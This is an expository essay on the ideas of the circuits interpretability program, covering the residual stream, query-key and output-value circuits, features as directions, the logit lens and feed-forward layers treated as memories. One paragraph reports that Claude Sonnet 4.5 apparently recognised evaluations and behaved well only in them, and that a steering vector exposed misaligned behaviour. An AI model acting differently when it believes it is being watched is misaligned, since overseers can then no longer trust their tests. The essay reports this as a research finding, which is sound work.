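# What the circuits program contributed as ideas: the residual stream, features as directions and superposition

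## The circuits program and the question of its conceptual contribution

The circuits program is a line of research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, using the numbers inside them to work out what computation they perform. It began at OpenAI in 2020 with a series of articles about an image classifier. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and began applying the approach to language models in 2021. The wider field that grew up around this work is called mechanistic interpretability.

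Complete reverse-engineering of a large model is still a distant goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that progress toward that goal had disappointed them, in their own work and in other people's, and that they had turned to narrower problems with measurable results. One defence of the circuits program is that its most valuable and lasting product is a way of describing networks, rather than its tools. On this view, the parts of a network communicate through a shared channel, and the network represents properties of text as directions in a space, with far more properties than the space has dimensions. Researchers who build lie detectors for language models, or who adjust a model's behaviour from the inside, often describe their work in these terms. Judging whether they owe the ideas to the circuits program takes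 some history and some knowledge of how the networks work.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text and gives a probability for each word piece that might come next.

The text first has to become numbers. A fixed procedure splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a set vocabulary. A lookup table called the embedding then supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In an example from a Northeastern University course page, "cat" becomes a list of 768 numbers. In the largest models, the list can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

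These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves from one token position to another. Several attention heads work side by side in each layer, and every head does two things. It sets weights: the head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one, compares them, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It also moves content: the head computes a "value" vector at each position, averages these using the weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

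$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this formula has two parts that researchers can study separately. The weights $A$ determine where information comes from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives.

The second part of a layer is the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the values of its neurons (typically four times as many neurons as the vector has numbers), applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Both parts of the layer add their output to the existing vector, and this running sum is the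 residual stream.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into probabilities. To write a sentence, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The embedding and unembedding can do little on their own. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding matrix $W_E$ feeds straight into the unembedding matrix $W_U$, so the whole model is the product $W_U W_E$. Without attention to bring in earlier tokens, it has access only to the current one, so the best it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

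### Activations, directions and features

At each layer, a transformer has a vector of numbers for every token position. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. If each vector has 768 numbers, an activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector $v$ in that space. The dot product $v \cdot x$, with $v$ scaled to length 1, measures how far an activation $x$ extends along $v$. A direction can line up with a single neuron or coordinate, but it generally mixes many of them.

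A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, such as "this text is French". The idea that networks represent features as directions is a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Many writers nonetheless include this hypothesis in their definition of a feature. For example, Naseem's survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts.

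In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022, Chris Olah admitted that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat", while requiring that a person be able to put a feature into words would exclude those that humans don't understand. Olah, who has led much of the circuits program, preferred to define features as whatever independent units a representation breaks down into, and he conceded that this is fuzzy.

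Two tools that matter for safety work directly use directions. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher collects activations from statements already labelled true or false and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the activation $x$ comes from a true statement. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A steering vector $v$ is added to activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way.

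### From an image classifier to language models

The program's first subject was InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. The introduction to the series at Distill, an online journal of machine learning, asked what would happen if a group simply went through the model neuron by neuron and tried to understand each one and its connections. The opening essay, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out three claims that would make such an effort worthwhile:

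1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which are subgraphs of the network small enough for people to study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

The evidence behind them was uneven. For the first claim, the essay had a detailed case in a family of neurons that detect curves. Olah and colleagues checked these neurons in seven ways. For example, they generated images that excite a neuron as strongly as possible, and they rotated curves and saw one neuron stop responding as its neighbour started. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it closely mimicked the original. Another neuron was an awkward case because it responded to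 cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The claim is about directions because some neurons, like this one, are not sensible units on their own.

The essay supports its second claim with a car detector that combines windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which the essay calls superposition. The evidence for universality, which the essay describes as anecdotal, is that curve detectors and a few other simple features recurred across several image models.

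Olah and colleagues presented all three claims as speculative. They meant them both as empirical statements about networks and as "normative claims about how it's useful to understand them". They modeled them on the cell theory of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in this period. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, then the dominant approach in computer vision, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. The program was new compared with those methods, but it looked less new when it moved to language in 2021, because researchers in natural language processing had been probing, locating and intervening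 on the internal representations of language models for years. The newcomers had largely not noticed that work.

The move forced the Anthropic group to start again from very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. Their main finding was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B A B A, it attends to the token that followed an earlier A, which is B, and raises the probability that B comes next. It relies on a head in the layer below that has already passed information from each token to the one after it. The group acknowledged that they had made little progress on feed-forward layers, which contain most of the parameters of any real model. Their way of describing the architecture did carry over to large models, including the term "residual stream", which they chose for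 vectors that had previously been called embeddings.

### Framings and techniques

A framing is a description of what researchers should look for, while a technique is a procedure they can run.

Elhage and colleagues compared their aim for transformers to decompiling, in which a programmer who has only a compiled binary patiently recovers something like readable source code. Olah's 2022 note spells out the analogy. The network's parameters are the binary, the architecture is the processor that runs it, activations are the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction is a variable. A reader can't understand a line of code such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for, just as one can't understand a weight without knowing which features it connects. Finding the variables therefore comes first, and Olah calls this arguably "the central task". The analogy is a framing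 and provides no method for finding them.

One example of a technique comes from Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. According to Google DeepMind's team, Anthropic researchers derived a steering vector for "this is an evaluation" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The team warns that it is hard to be sure whether such a change reflects lower awareness of the test or a side effect of the intervention. The method worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model.

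Following that recipe doesn't require having reverse-engineered a circuit. But it would be strange to try it without already suspecting that a property like "this is an evaluation" might correspond to a direction, and that moving along that direction would leave most other things unchanged. The technique therefore relies on this framing, which may have come from somewhere other than the circuits program.

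Framings are also harder to trace than techniques. A paper normally has to describe and cite an algorithm it uses, but it may talk of "the honesty direction" without citing anyone for the assumption that there is one. Framings are harder to refute, too. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the later edition of a 2024 Anthropic report on features in a Claude model, describes features and superposition as "a pragmatically useful theory" while saying that it has not had much testing.

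### Priority, dependence and counterfactual contribution

Arguments about what the circuits program contributed tend to conflate three questions. The first is priority, or who stated an idea first. The second is dependence, or who used the idea and how much their work needed it. A later paper might show no trace of an idea, borrow only its notation, adopt it as a working hypothesis, or contain a step that would fail without it. The third is counterfactual contribution, or how events and their timing would have differed if the program had never existed.

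The history of activation patching shows how the answers can differ. Researchers use this technique to find which parts of a network matter for a given output. A researcher runs the network on one prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the matching activation with the saved one. If the output shifts toward the answer for the first prompt, the saved activation carried information that affected the output. Neel Nanda's widely read 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed the technique to ROME, a paper from the same year on editing facts in language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups, Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

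The 2020 papers deserve the credit for priority. But a newcomer who learned patching from Nanda's guide and the ROME paper, and then built a project on it, depended on ROME for an essential step and may never have read the earlier work. Two published versions of the technique were already available when ROME appeared, so the field would probably still have had it without ROME, though perhaps later and with fewer users. This is an inference from the publication dates.

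The circuits program's own papers make only modest claims to priority. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that others had already suggested ideas along the lines of the first and third of their claims. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their mathematical observations about transformers were mostly not novel, and named an earlier paper that had derived the same decomposition of a network into paths. They described their contribution as using such observations for interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a larger claim for Olah, though it concerns the research program rather than any particular idea. He says Olah was one of the first to attempt a truly systematic program for opening the black box. Amodei co-authored the 2021 paper and says that what he saw first-hand colours his account.

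Conceding priority does not settle the other two questions, since a group can popularise an old idea so effectively that everyone afterwards depends on that group's version. Two surveys show signs of this, although one would expect surveys of mechanistic interpretability to credit the program. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) organises the whole field around three objects of study that it takes from the 2020 essay, and Naseem's survey credits members of the program for its definitions of feature, superposition and residual stream. A paper on steering, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), calls linear directions a foundational assumption of its method and traces the early evidence for them to word embeddings, the vector representations of single words that researchers were studying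 years before the circuits program began. That method relies heavily on the idea of features as directions but could still depend only slightly on the program.

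## The residual stream as a shared channel

The residual stream is the program's idea closest to the architecture of a transformer. Every component adds its output to one running sum, and Elhage and colleagues used this fact to describe how distant parts of a network affect one another. Much of their description is algebra that anyone can check from the definition of the model, but part is conjecture about what trained models do with the sum.

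### A sum of contributions

Write $x_0$ for a token's embedding and $o_1, \dots, o_n$ for the vectors that the heads and feed-forward layers add at that position. After the last layer, the stream holds

$$x = x_0 + o_1 + \dots + o_n .$$

Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $u$, its row in the unembedding matrix, and the token's score is the dot product $u \cdot x$. The dot product distributes over the sum, so

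$$u \cdot x = u \cdot x_0 + u \cdot o_1 + \dots + u \cdot o_n ,$$

and every component makes a definite direct contribution to the score of every token.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and the token's unembedding vector is (1, 1):

| Component | Vector it adds | Stream afterwards | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Attention head | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 2 |
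| Feed-forward layer | (−1, 1) | (0, 3) | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3, which is also the dot product of (1, 1) with the final stream (0, 3). The feed-forward layer contributes nothing to this token's score, but it sets the first coordinate of the stream to 0. For a token whose unembedding vector is (1, 0), it contributes −1, which cancels the embedding's contribution.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers can affect one another only through it. In their terms, a component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

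Each attention head also adds its own output to the residual stream, though this is less obvious than it is for whole layers. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), which introduced the transformer, stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. The answer is exactly the same if you cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head, multiply each head's result by its own block, and add up the outputs. The stacked version runs faster on hardware, but the additive version is easier to reason about because each head is a separate term in the sum.

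### Query-key and output-value circuits

The separation between where a head looks and what it moves comes down to two matrix products. Before normalisation, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is proportional to

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j .$$

The query and key matrices appear only as the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues write as $W_{QK}$, and the value and output matrices only as $W_O W_V$, or $W_{OV}$. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, both products are 768 by 768 matrices with rank at most 64. A head therefore copies at most 64 dimensions of information out of 768.

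The separation is easiest to see in a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Its heads read token embeddings directly, so multiplying $W_{QK}$ by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. This table, the query-key circuit, determines how strongly one token attends to an earlier one. Multiplying $W_{OV}$ by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a second table, the output-value circuit, which shows how much attending to a given token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries.

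Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for large entries and found patterns they call skip-trigrams, each made up of an earlier token, the current token, and the token that the head then makes more likely. Much of what the heads do is copying. By a measure based on the eigenvalues of the output-value circuit, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied, though the group warned that the measure is imperfect.

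The separation also explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The current token, "in" or "at", affects only how much the head attends to "keep". When it does attend to "keep", it raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models.

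Nearly all of the nonlinearity in an attention-only transformer comes from computing its attention weights. If those weights are saved from one run and held fixed in a second, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, apart from layer normalisation.

### Virtual weights and separate subspaces

Suppose an early layer writes through an output matrix $W_O^1$ and a later layer reads through an input matrix $W_I^2$. The early layer's internal values reach the later layer multiplied by $W_I^2 W_O^1$, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. In the two-dimensional example, the head writes along (0, 1). A later neuron with input weights (0, 1) has a virtual weight of 1 from that head, while a neuron with input weights (1, 0) has a virtual weight of 0 and receives nothing directly from it.

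Researchers can compute virtual weights from the parameters without running the model, so a large virtual weight shows only that one component could affect another. The two may never be active on the same text.

An earlier head's output can affect a later head's query, key or value, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. The induction head uses K-composition. It builds its keys from the output of the previous-token head in the layer below, so the current token's query matches the key one position after that token's earlier occurrence.

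To find such links, they proposed a composition score,

$$\frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F},$$

where $W_1$ is the earlier head's output-value matrix, $W_2$ is the matrix with which the later head reads, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads the dimensions that the earlier head writes to. In their two-layer model, it appeared that only one first-layer head took part in any substantial composition.

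The group later corrected that finding after discovering that their software had multiplied the factors in a different order when computing the norm of the product, which gives a different number. The corrected plot still shows the link between the induction heads and the previous-token head, but two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Because heads are small compared with the stream, two heads can use separate subspaces and barely interact. But there are too many neurons for each to have its own dimension. With four neurons per stream dimension in each feed-forward layer, a 50-layer model has 100 times as many neurons as stream dimensions before its midpoint and 100 times as many after it.

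Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some components specialise in clearing space in the stream. Some neurons have output weights that point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so they detect a pattern and subtract it. Some attention heads attend mainly to their own position and add back roughly the negative of the information they read there. The researchers offered this as a possible reading and noted that such components might delete information only in certain cases.

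### Where the picture is exact and where it bends

The additive equation itself is exact. Complications begin when components read from the sum.

In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, layer normalisation comes before each read. It subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by a measure of their spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed operation that researchers can fold into neighbouring weights. The division scales the whole vector by one number, so the contributions 1, 2 and 0 in the example would keep their proportions. But that number depends on the entire vector, so a component that writes a very large vector reduces the effect of everything else in the stream. Paths through different layers are also scaled by different factors, which makes them hard to compare, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge.

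Feed-forward layers are a further complication, because virtual weights can't be chained through their nonlinear function. Suppose the feed-forward layer in the example has one neuron, which reads the second coordinate of the stream. The neuron adds nothing until that coordinate exceeds 1, then adds (−1, 1) multiplied by the excess. When the stream is (1, 2), the excess is 1 and the layer adds (−1, 1), as in the table.

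Suppose a researcher adds the vector (0, 2) to the stream just before this layer. The stream becomes (1, 4), the excess is 3, and the layer adds (−3, 3). The final stream is (−2, 7) instead of (0, 3), so adding (0, 2) changes the result by (−2, 4). If the researcher instead removes the head, the neuron does not activate and the final stream is (1, 0). This raises the score of the token with unembedding vector (1, 0) from 0 to 1, even though the head's direct contribution to that score was 0.

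*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University website, argues that the additive structure doesn't guarantee the final effect of adding a vector, because a vector added at one layer changes what every later layer computes. The note therefore recommends judging steering vectors and the logit lens (which applies the unembedding to intermediate layers) by their empirical results rather than by appealing to the architecture. It allows that residual connections may help training find functions on which additive changes work well.

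The note also argues that the sum isn't special to residual networks. One can write the output of an ordinary chain of layers as a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the last layer and 0 for the rest. This is persuasive as an argument about interventions. It is a weaker argument against using the sum to attribute a score to components, because the chain's sum has only one nonzero term. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, the residual sum divides a score among 144 heads, 12 feed-forward layers and the embedding.

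The note also objects that a feed-forward layer's output isn't a linear function of its neurons' values, because a normalisation step follows. This is true of the note's formula, which normalises the layer's output, but not of the models that Elhage and colleagues describe, which normalise only what a layer reads from the stream. More convincingly, the note points out that a feed-forward layer whose matrices have full rank can read every dimension of the stream. The idea of separate subspaces therefore fits attention heads and single neurons better than whole feed-forward layers.

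Elhage and colleagues also claimed that the stream has no "privileged basis". Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture gives no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. Training can still favour some coordinates, and the coordinates of trained models have turned out not to be interchangeable. One plausible cause is Adam, an optimiser many developers use. It scales its step separately for each parameter, so rotating the space changes the course of training.

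### A test in GPT-2

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested how well the channel picture describes a trained model, using a circuit in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had already worked out. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One head detects that a name has occurred twice. Several "inhibition" heads pass that signal on to a "mover" head, which copies a name to the output. The signal makes the mover head attend less to the first "John". These heads are in different layers, with other layers between them.

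The composition score failed to pick out these known links from the weights alone. Pairs of heads that interact in the circuit didn't reliably score higher than randomly chosen pairs, and the group cites earlier work that also found the score very noisy outside toy models.

They then used the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top ,$$

a sum of pieces that each connect one input direction to one output direction. A head's matrix has 64 such pieces in GPT-2 Small. With the pieces scored separately, the links stood out. One piece of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with the mover head. The head that detects repeated names communicates with the inhibition heads mainly through two of its pieces. These cases are examples of Q- and V-composition. For K-composition, the kind that induction heads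 use, they found no comparable low-dimensional channel.

A high score on weights doesn't prove that the model uses a channel, so Merullo and colleagues intervened on the channel. For all but one of the inhibition heads, setting the top-scoring piece to zero reduced the mover head's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7% to 14%. They also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of that piece's output direction. Scaling this output one way made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and scaling it the other way made the head avoid the second. The channel evidently carries a name's position in the list, not the name itself.

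Such a narrow channel should have limited capacity, and the study found signs of this. Its "laundry list" task gives the model a list of objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and asks for the missing one. By varying three pieces of the inhibition heads together, Merullo and colleagues mapped a three-dimensional space in which different regions make the mover head attend to different items. With around nine or ten items on the list, the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the three pieces to suitable values raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-item lists, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four items. This is good evidence that the channel controls retrieval, but the method can't improve the model on questions with unknown answers, because the values depend on the position of the correct answer.

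The study supports the channel view, but the evidence is narrow. In this circuit, heads several layers apart communicate through one or two dimensions of the stream, as Elhage and colleagues had proposed. Their method for finding such channels had to be modified before it worked outside toy models. Merullo and colleagues also started with heads whose roles they knew, in a small and very well-studied model. Their own method has trouble with rotary position embeddings, a popular technique that applies a position-dependent step between query and key, so a head no longer has one fixed query-key matrix to decompose.

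*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that nobody had mapped how common such channels are in a whole model. It applies the 2021 score, which it calls a coupling coefficient, to every possible connection among the heads, neurons and embedding matrices of full transformers. Among other things, it examines whether heads mostly communicate with the next layer or over long distances. Such basic questions were still open nearly five years after Elhage and colleagues proposed viewing the residual stream as a shared channel.

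### Residual networks before 2021

The additive structure came from image recognition. Making plain networks deeper had at some point begun to make them worse, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) addressed this by having each block of layers add its output to its input, $y = F(x) + x$. A few months later, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) wrote out what happens when every block does this without any further processing of the sum:

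$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} F(x_i, W_i) .$$

This equation matches the one for a transformer's residual stream, with blocks of an image network in place of heads and feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues trace the design back to highway networks and LSTMs, two earlier architectures from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group. They also note that residual networks for images often apply a nonlinear function to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it, which makes the transformer version unusually simple.

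In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber argued that successive layers refine their estimates of the same features. The standard view was that each layer computes a new and more abstract representation. They also showed that highway and residual networks both follow directly from the idea of refinement. Earlier that year, *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* had connected residual networks with recurrent ones, which apply the same step repeatedly. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) returned to the idea of refinement.

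A network can use the residual stream for both refinement and communication. In refinement, the layers keep improving one shared estimate. The stream can also carry many messages at once, including some that matter only to two components far apart.

A separate line of work treated a residual network as a collection of paths. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of these paths intact, whereas deleting a layer from an ordinary network cuts its only path. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) based the conclusion in its title on experiments that removed layers from trained networks.

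*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested the ensemble reading with wide, shallow networks in which each block adds up several functions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, a 14-layer network of this kind misclassified 6.42% of test images, compared with 6.61% for a 110-layer residual network with the same number of parameters. This fits the idea that long paths matter little. But some depth was still useful, since the error rate was 6.37% for an improved 110-layer design and 7.37% for an 8-layer version of the wide network.

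The closest precedent for the 2021 framework, and the one that Elhage and colleagues single out, is a paper on transformers that appeared nine months earlier, *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021). It writes the output of an attention-only network as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. The derivation treats a layer's heads as separate terms in a sum, and merges the query and key matrices into one product and the value and output matrices into another. A network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $(H+1)^L$ paths. For 12 layers of 12 heads, that is about 23 trillion, which helps explain why Elhage and colleagues carried out their own full expansion only for very small models.

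Dong and colleagues used the decomposition to prove that attention layers alone, without skip connections or feed-forward layers, drive the vectors at all token positions toward the same value extremely fast as the network gets deeper. Skip connections prevent this because they preserve short paths through the network. The proof didn't require finding out what any particular path does. The paper connects its result to the earlier work on ensembles of shallow networks.

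### What the 2021 framework added

By December 2021, the additive equation was more than five years old, and the path expansion had been in print since March. Elhage and colleagues' contribution was to use these equations to explain individual behaviours. Greff and colleagues had asked why deep residual networks succeed, and Dong and colleagues had asked why transformers need skip connections, whereas Elhage and colleagues asked which head makes a model predict a particular token and which earlier head supplied its information. To answer this, they interpreted a virtual weight as a connection between named components, a subspace as room for a message, and a vector pointing the opposite way as a deletion. They also distinguished the three routes by which one head can affect another and proposed a score for finding them. The first result was the induction head. Anyone who accepted the earlier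 mathematics could have taken these steps, but the precedents that Elhage and colleagues cite used it for other purposes.

The name "residual stream" is harder to date. Elhage and colleagues (2021) introduce it as "what we call the 'residual stream'" and apply it to older architectures from Schmidhuber's group. In *Formulation*, notes for a university course, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) credit the 2021 paper with introducing the idea of the residual stream, along with the query-key and output-value circuits. This is reasonable evidence that interpretability researchers learned the term from that paper, though someone working on residual networks could have used it earlier.

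## Reading hidden states in the vocabulary

Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so a vector from the middle of the network has the same format as the one the unembedding normally receives. Researchers can therefore apply the unembedding to an intermediate activation and read the result as scores over words. They can do the same with many of the network's weights. A pseudonymous blogger and a group of academic language researchers both used this method in 2020. Neither cited the other or the circuits program.

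### The logit lens

The blogger, nostalgebraist, had been working with GPT-2 and published the method on the forum LessWrong in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes an activation $h$ from any layer, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) .$$

Sorting the scores gives a list of top tokens. At the last layer, these are the model's predictions. At an earlier layer, they are what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

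One of the original examples uses the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input to a 48-layer GPT-2. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the correct next token is "oregressive". At some earlier layers the top token is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later layers switch to "oregressive". Across the passage, the first layers sometimes give nonsense. Later layers give words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, often long before the last layer.

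The lens was not guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, as nostalgebraist pointed out. Applying the unembedding to the intermediate vectors would then produce nonsense. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to change the vector only slightly, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

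Under that explanation, early layers should also resemble the input token, but mostly they did not. After a single layer, the distribution over words already looked more like the final output than like the input. An addendum qualified this finding by noting that some input tokens, especially rare ones such as "plasma", keep a fairly high rank in later layers, perhaps so that the model can copy them later. The name "lens" was a caveat, since nostalgebraist expected activations to hold other information that word scores can't show.

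It is not entirely clear who introduced the technique first. A commenter under the post pointed to a paper on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, that had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before. But the post made the method known. Teaching material from the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, presents it as the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model.

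### Feed-forward layers as memories

The academic route began with weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wanted to know what feed-forward layers do, since most research on transformers had concentrated on attention. Leaving out constant terms, they wrote the layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i ,$$

where $f$ is the nonlinear function. Each neuron has a "key" $k_i$, its input weights, and a "value" $v_i$, its output weights. When the input matches a key, the layer adds the corresponding value to the stream in proportion to the match.

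*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the analogy with a memory to the original transformer paper of 2017, and Geva and colleagues credit a 2019 paper that built on it. Their own contribution was to examine what individual memories contain.

They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 65,536 keys in all, and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each sampled key, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted some pattern. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes". Topics such as television shows became more common from layer 10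 upward.

This is good evidence about what activates the keys most strongly, but it leaves out their weaker activations. Only one student annotated each key, and the annotators saw no sets of random sentences for comparison.

The researchers read each value $v_i$ by multiplying it by the output embedding, which plays the role of the unembedding, and taking the top-scoring token. They compared this token with the one that actually followed the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched up to layer 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rate climbed to 3.5%, small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. So a key that detects a phrase sometimes has a value that predicts the phrase's next word. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers might work in a different space, in which case the output embedding would not decode their values correctly.

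They also applied the same reading to the running sum between layers, which is the logit lens, though they didn't call it that. For roughly a third of examples, the sum's top token already matched the model's final prediction in the bottom few layers.

### From memories to concepts

About fifteen months later, the group changed its account of the values. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) proposed that a value vector promotes a whole concept instead of one particular next word.

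Suppose a neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the stream, where $m_i$ is the strength of its activation, and let $u_w$ be the unembedding vector of the word $w$. The word's score rises by $m_i\,(u_w \cdot v_i)$. Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, its probability is therefore multiplied by

$$e^{\,m_i\,(u_w \cdot v_i)} .$$

For example, with $m_i = 2$ and $u_w \cdot v_i = 0.5$, the factor is about 2.7. The text affects only $m_i$, since the weights fix $u_w \cdot v_i$. Researchers can therefore rank the entire vocabulary for a neuron without running the model. One value vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" among its top words.

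To see how typical this was, the researchers sampled ten value vectors per layer from the Wikipedia model and from a 12-layer GPT-2, 280 in total. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each vector and marked any pattern shared by at least four tokens, which took 8.5 minutes per vector on average. This time the researchers included a control of random vectors with the same mean and spread. The students also annotated the complete outputs of feed-forward layers, each of which adds up thousands of value vectors. The table gives the share of top tokens they assigned to a concept. For the value vectors and the complete outputs, it leaves out patterns of stopwords or punctuation.

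| What the students read | GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Complete layer outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The random vectors show how easily people find patterns in noise. The gap between real and random vectors is wider for patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the top tokens for GPT-2's real vectors and 4% for the random ones. Even so, almost two thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues believe the annotators missed many patterns because the words came without context and were often rare or incomplete. The complete outputs were hard to read, so the individual neuron was the more useful unit here.

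In 2020 the group conjectured that feed-forward layers might "veto" the current leading word. But the study's 2022 measurements suggested that words mostly lost first place because the layers promoted other words. The strongest neurons' contributions to the words that lost first place averaged close to zero.

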